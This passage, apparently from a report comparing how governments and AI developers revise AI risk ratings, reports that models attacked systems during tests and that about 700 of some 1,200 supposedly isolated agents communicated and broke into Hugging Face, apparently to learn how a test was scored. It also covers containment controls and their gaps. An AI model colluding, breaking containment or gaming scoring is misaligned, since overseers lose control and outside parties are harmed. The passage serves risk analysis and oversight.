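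Anthropic attributed the higher rating to recent security incidents involving its models, including cyber attacks that three models carried out during internal tests, which it disclosed in June. The same report describes an unreleased model, more capable than Claude Mythos 5, that Anthropic's staff were using heavily for programming and engineering. Anthropic considered that model a smaller advance than Mythos Preview, and did not give the model's abilities as the reason for the increase.

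The incidents are therefore better evidence about models' behaviour and containment than about their skill. Martin reported that most of the models that reached real systems that summer used basic means, such as exposed login details. Models had probably been able to do that for some time. If so, Anthropic's earlier rating of "very low" was already too optimistic when the company chose it, and part of the increase corrected that error.

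How far to raise the estimate depends on whether the three models' attacks had a common cause. Suppose an assessor had expected one such incident every ten years and gave that estimate as much weight as ten years of observation with one incident. Three independent incidents in the next year would raise the estimated rate from 0.1 to 4/11, or 0.36 a year. If one fault in the tests had caused all three, they would count as a single incident, and the new rate would be 2/11, or 0.18 a year. Both rates justify a higher rating.

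SC Media's account gives no percentage for either "very low" or "low." Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 very low but not completely negligible, without giving a number. On Staffordshire's scale, the same change of label would be from under 0.2% to 0.2–1%. On an example scale in NIST's SP 800-30, "very low" covers 0 to 4 points out of 100 and "low" covers 5 to 20. Readers can tell that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, but not whether it has doubled or increased tenfold, or what period the rating covers.

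The label may also combine likelihood with severity, so a risk owner at a company that uses Anthropic's models would have to separate the two before copying the rating into a register. It would be safer to treat the change as a reason to review the company's own entry on AI agents, because the likelihood in that entry depends on what access the company has given them.

Anthropic's August rating came about two months after the June disclosure. The incidents may not have prompted the report itself, because Anthropic's policy since February 2026 has been to publish one every three to six months. Anthropic also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the pace of AI progress, particularly if AI systems begin to improve themselves. In a risk register, that uncertainty would justify lowering the confidence rating as well as raising the score.

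### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had a more serious incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

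This break-in counts as one event when estimating how often such break-ins happen. It is also a severe example of common-cause failure. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of joining, OpenAI should have expected one or two to do so. An assessor who multiplied small, separate probabilities would have concluded that a joint attack by 700 agents was practically impossible, but that calculation no longer applied once the agents could communicate.

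OpenAI responded mainly by changing how it trains and contains its models. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also requires a review and a safety case (a written argument supported by evidence) before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

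These measures should reduce the likelihood of another break-in, whereas Anthropic's new rating is only a higher estimate of that likelihood. But customers can't tell from a list of controls how much risk is left. The 35-second limit, for example, starts when somebody gives the order, so the time taken to notice a problem may matter far more. The September incident came after the August pause, which suggests that the first round of changes had not dealt with every route out of the test environment.

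Google had covered part of this danger in its 2025 framework, which includes models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct them or shut them down. By then, Google had revised the framework twice since May 2024, about every eight months. The UK register is revised less often, but revising a framework changes the rules for judging models and doesn't necessarily change the judgement of any particular model.

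### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to asking AI developers for a risk register. Signing it is voluntary and gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. Its safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.

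Signatories have to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each of these risks. They may use numbers, but the code also accepts a word such as "moderate", or a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high impact". To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories define tiers mainly by capability and may add risk estimates. This is close to the compromise that Koessler and colleagues recommend.

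The rules on updating are more demanding. A signatory must revise its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples include new abilities gained through further training or extra tools, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one. If "a similar one" is read broadly, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face should have led Anthropic and Google to re-examine their own estimates.

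For its most capable models, a developer generally has to update the report at least every six months, and it reviews its whole framework every year. Deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities are much shorter: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These deadlines apply to the report of what happened, while the revised risk estimate only has to follow within a reasonable time. Regulators may therefore know about an incident for weeks before they learn what the developer thinks it implies.

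### Triggers, speed, evidence and outside review

The table compares how governments, companies and AI developers revise their assessments. Some entries describe a single revision and others a general procedure, so the speeds of revision are only roughly comparable.

| Body | Trigger | Speed | Main evidence | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes agencies | progress in AI | two to three months after Mythos | official judgement | joint text by five governments |
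| UK register | new edition or internal reassessment | about 18 months between editions | data, models, experts | expert panels |
| NCSC in December | AISI's test | weeks after the newest model's release | red-team test | AISI ran the test |
| Anthropic | incidents in its own tests | about two months | incidents, internal tests | METR staff, from October |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face break-in | about a month to the first pause | incident investigation | METR, then four embedded assessors |
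| Google | capability tests | framework revised about every eight months in 2024–25 | capability tests | outside testers for some models |
| EU code | incidents, near misses, new abilities | six-monthly updates | tests, risk models, incidents | outside evaluators, with exceptions |

The cyber agencies acted on evidence of capability, and in June the Five Eyes agencies did not wait for attacks to increase. Anthropic and OpenAI acted on incidents, partly because they had incidents to act on. But both companies had been testing their models' cyber skills for years and could have asked sooner what would happen if a model used those skills outside a test. Even so, learning from near misses in a laboratory does much less harm than learning from attacks on hospitals.

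Outside reviews differ most in what reviewers may see and publish. The UK government brings in experts from industry, charities and universities to challenge its scores, and part of the underlying assessment is secret. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, too late for them to examine the August rating from inside the company. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI agreed to similar work by METR and three other organisations, each within an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information or ask for a delay before they publish.

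Reviewers matter because the people who choose a rating often bear its cost. A higher score can oblige a government department to pay for new defences or lead an AI developer to delay a profitable product. Anthropic raised its own rating to "low", which is evidence that developers will sometimes do so. But outsiders cannot judge whether that rating was high enough without knowing what "low" means.

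Of these assessments, only the UK register publishes likelihoods that outsiders can compare with events. Anthropic's "low" and OpenAI's "High" don't allow such a check. At least 20 points on the UK's 2026 matrix lie in the 5–25% band. If those scores are right and each point stands for one event, one to five of the events should happen on average within their two-year or five-year periods. If ten happened, readers would have good reason to think the scores were too low.
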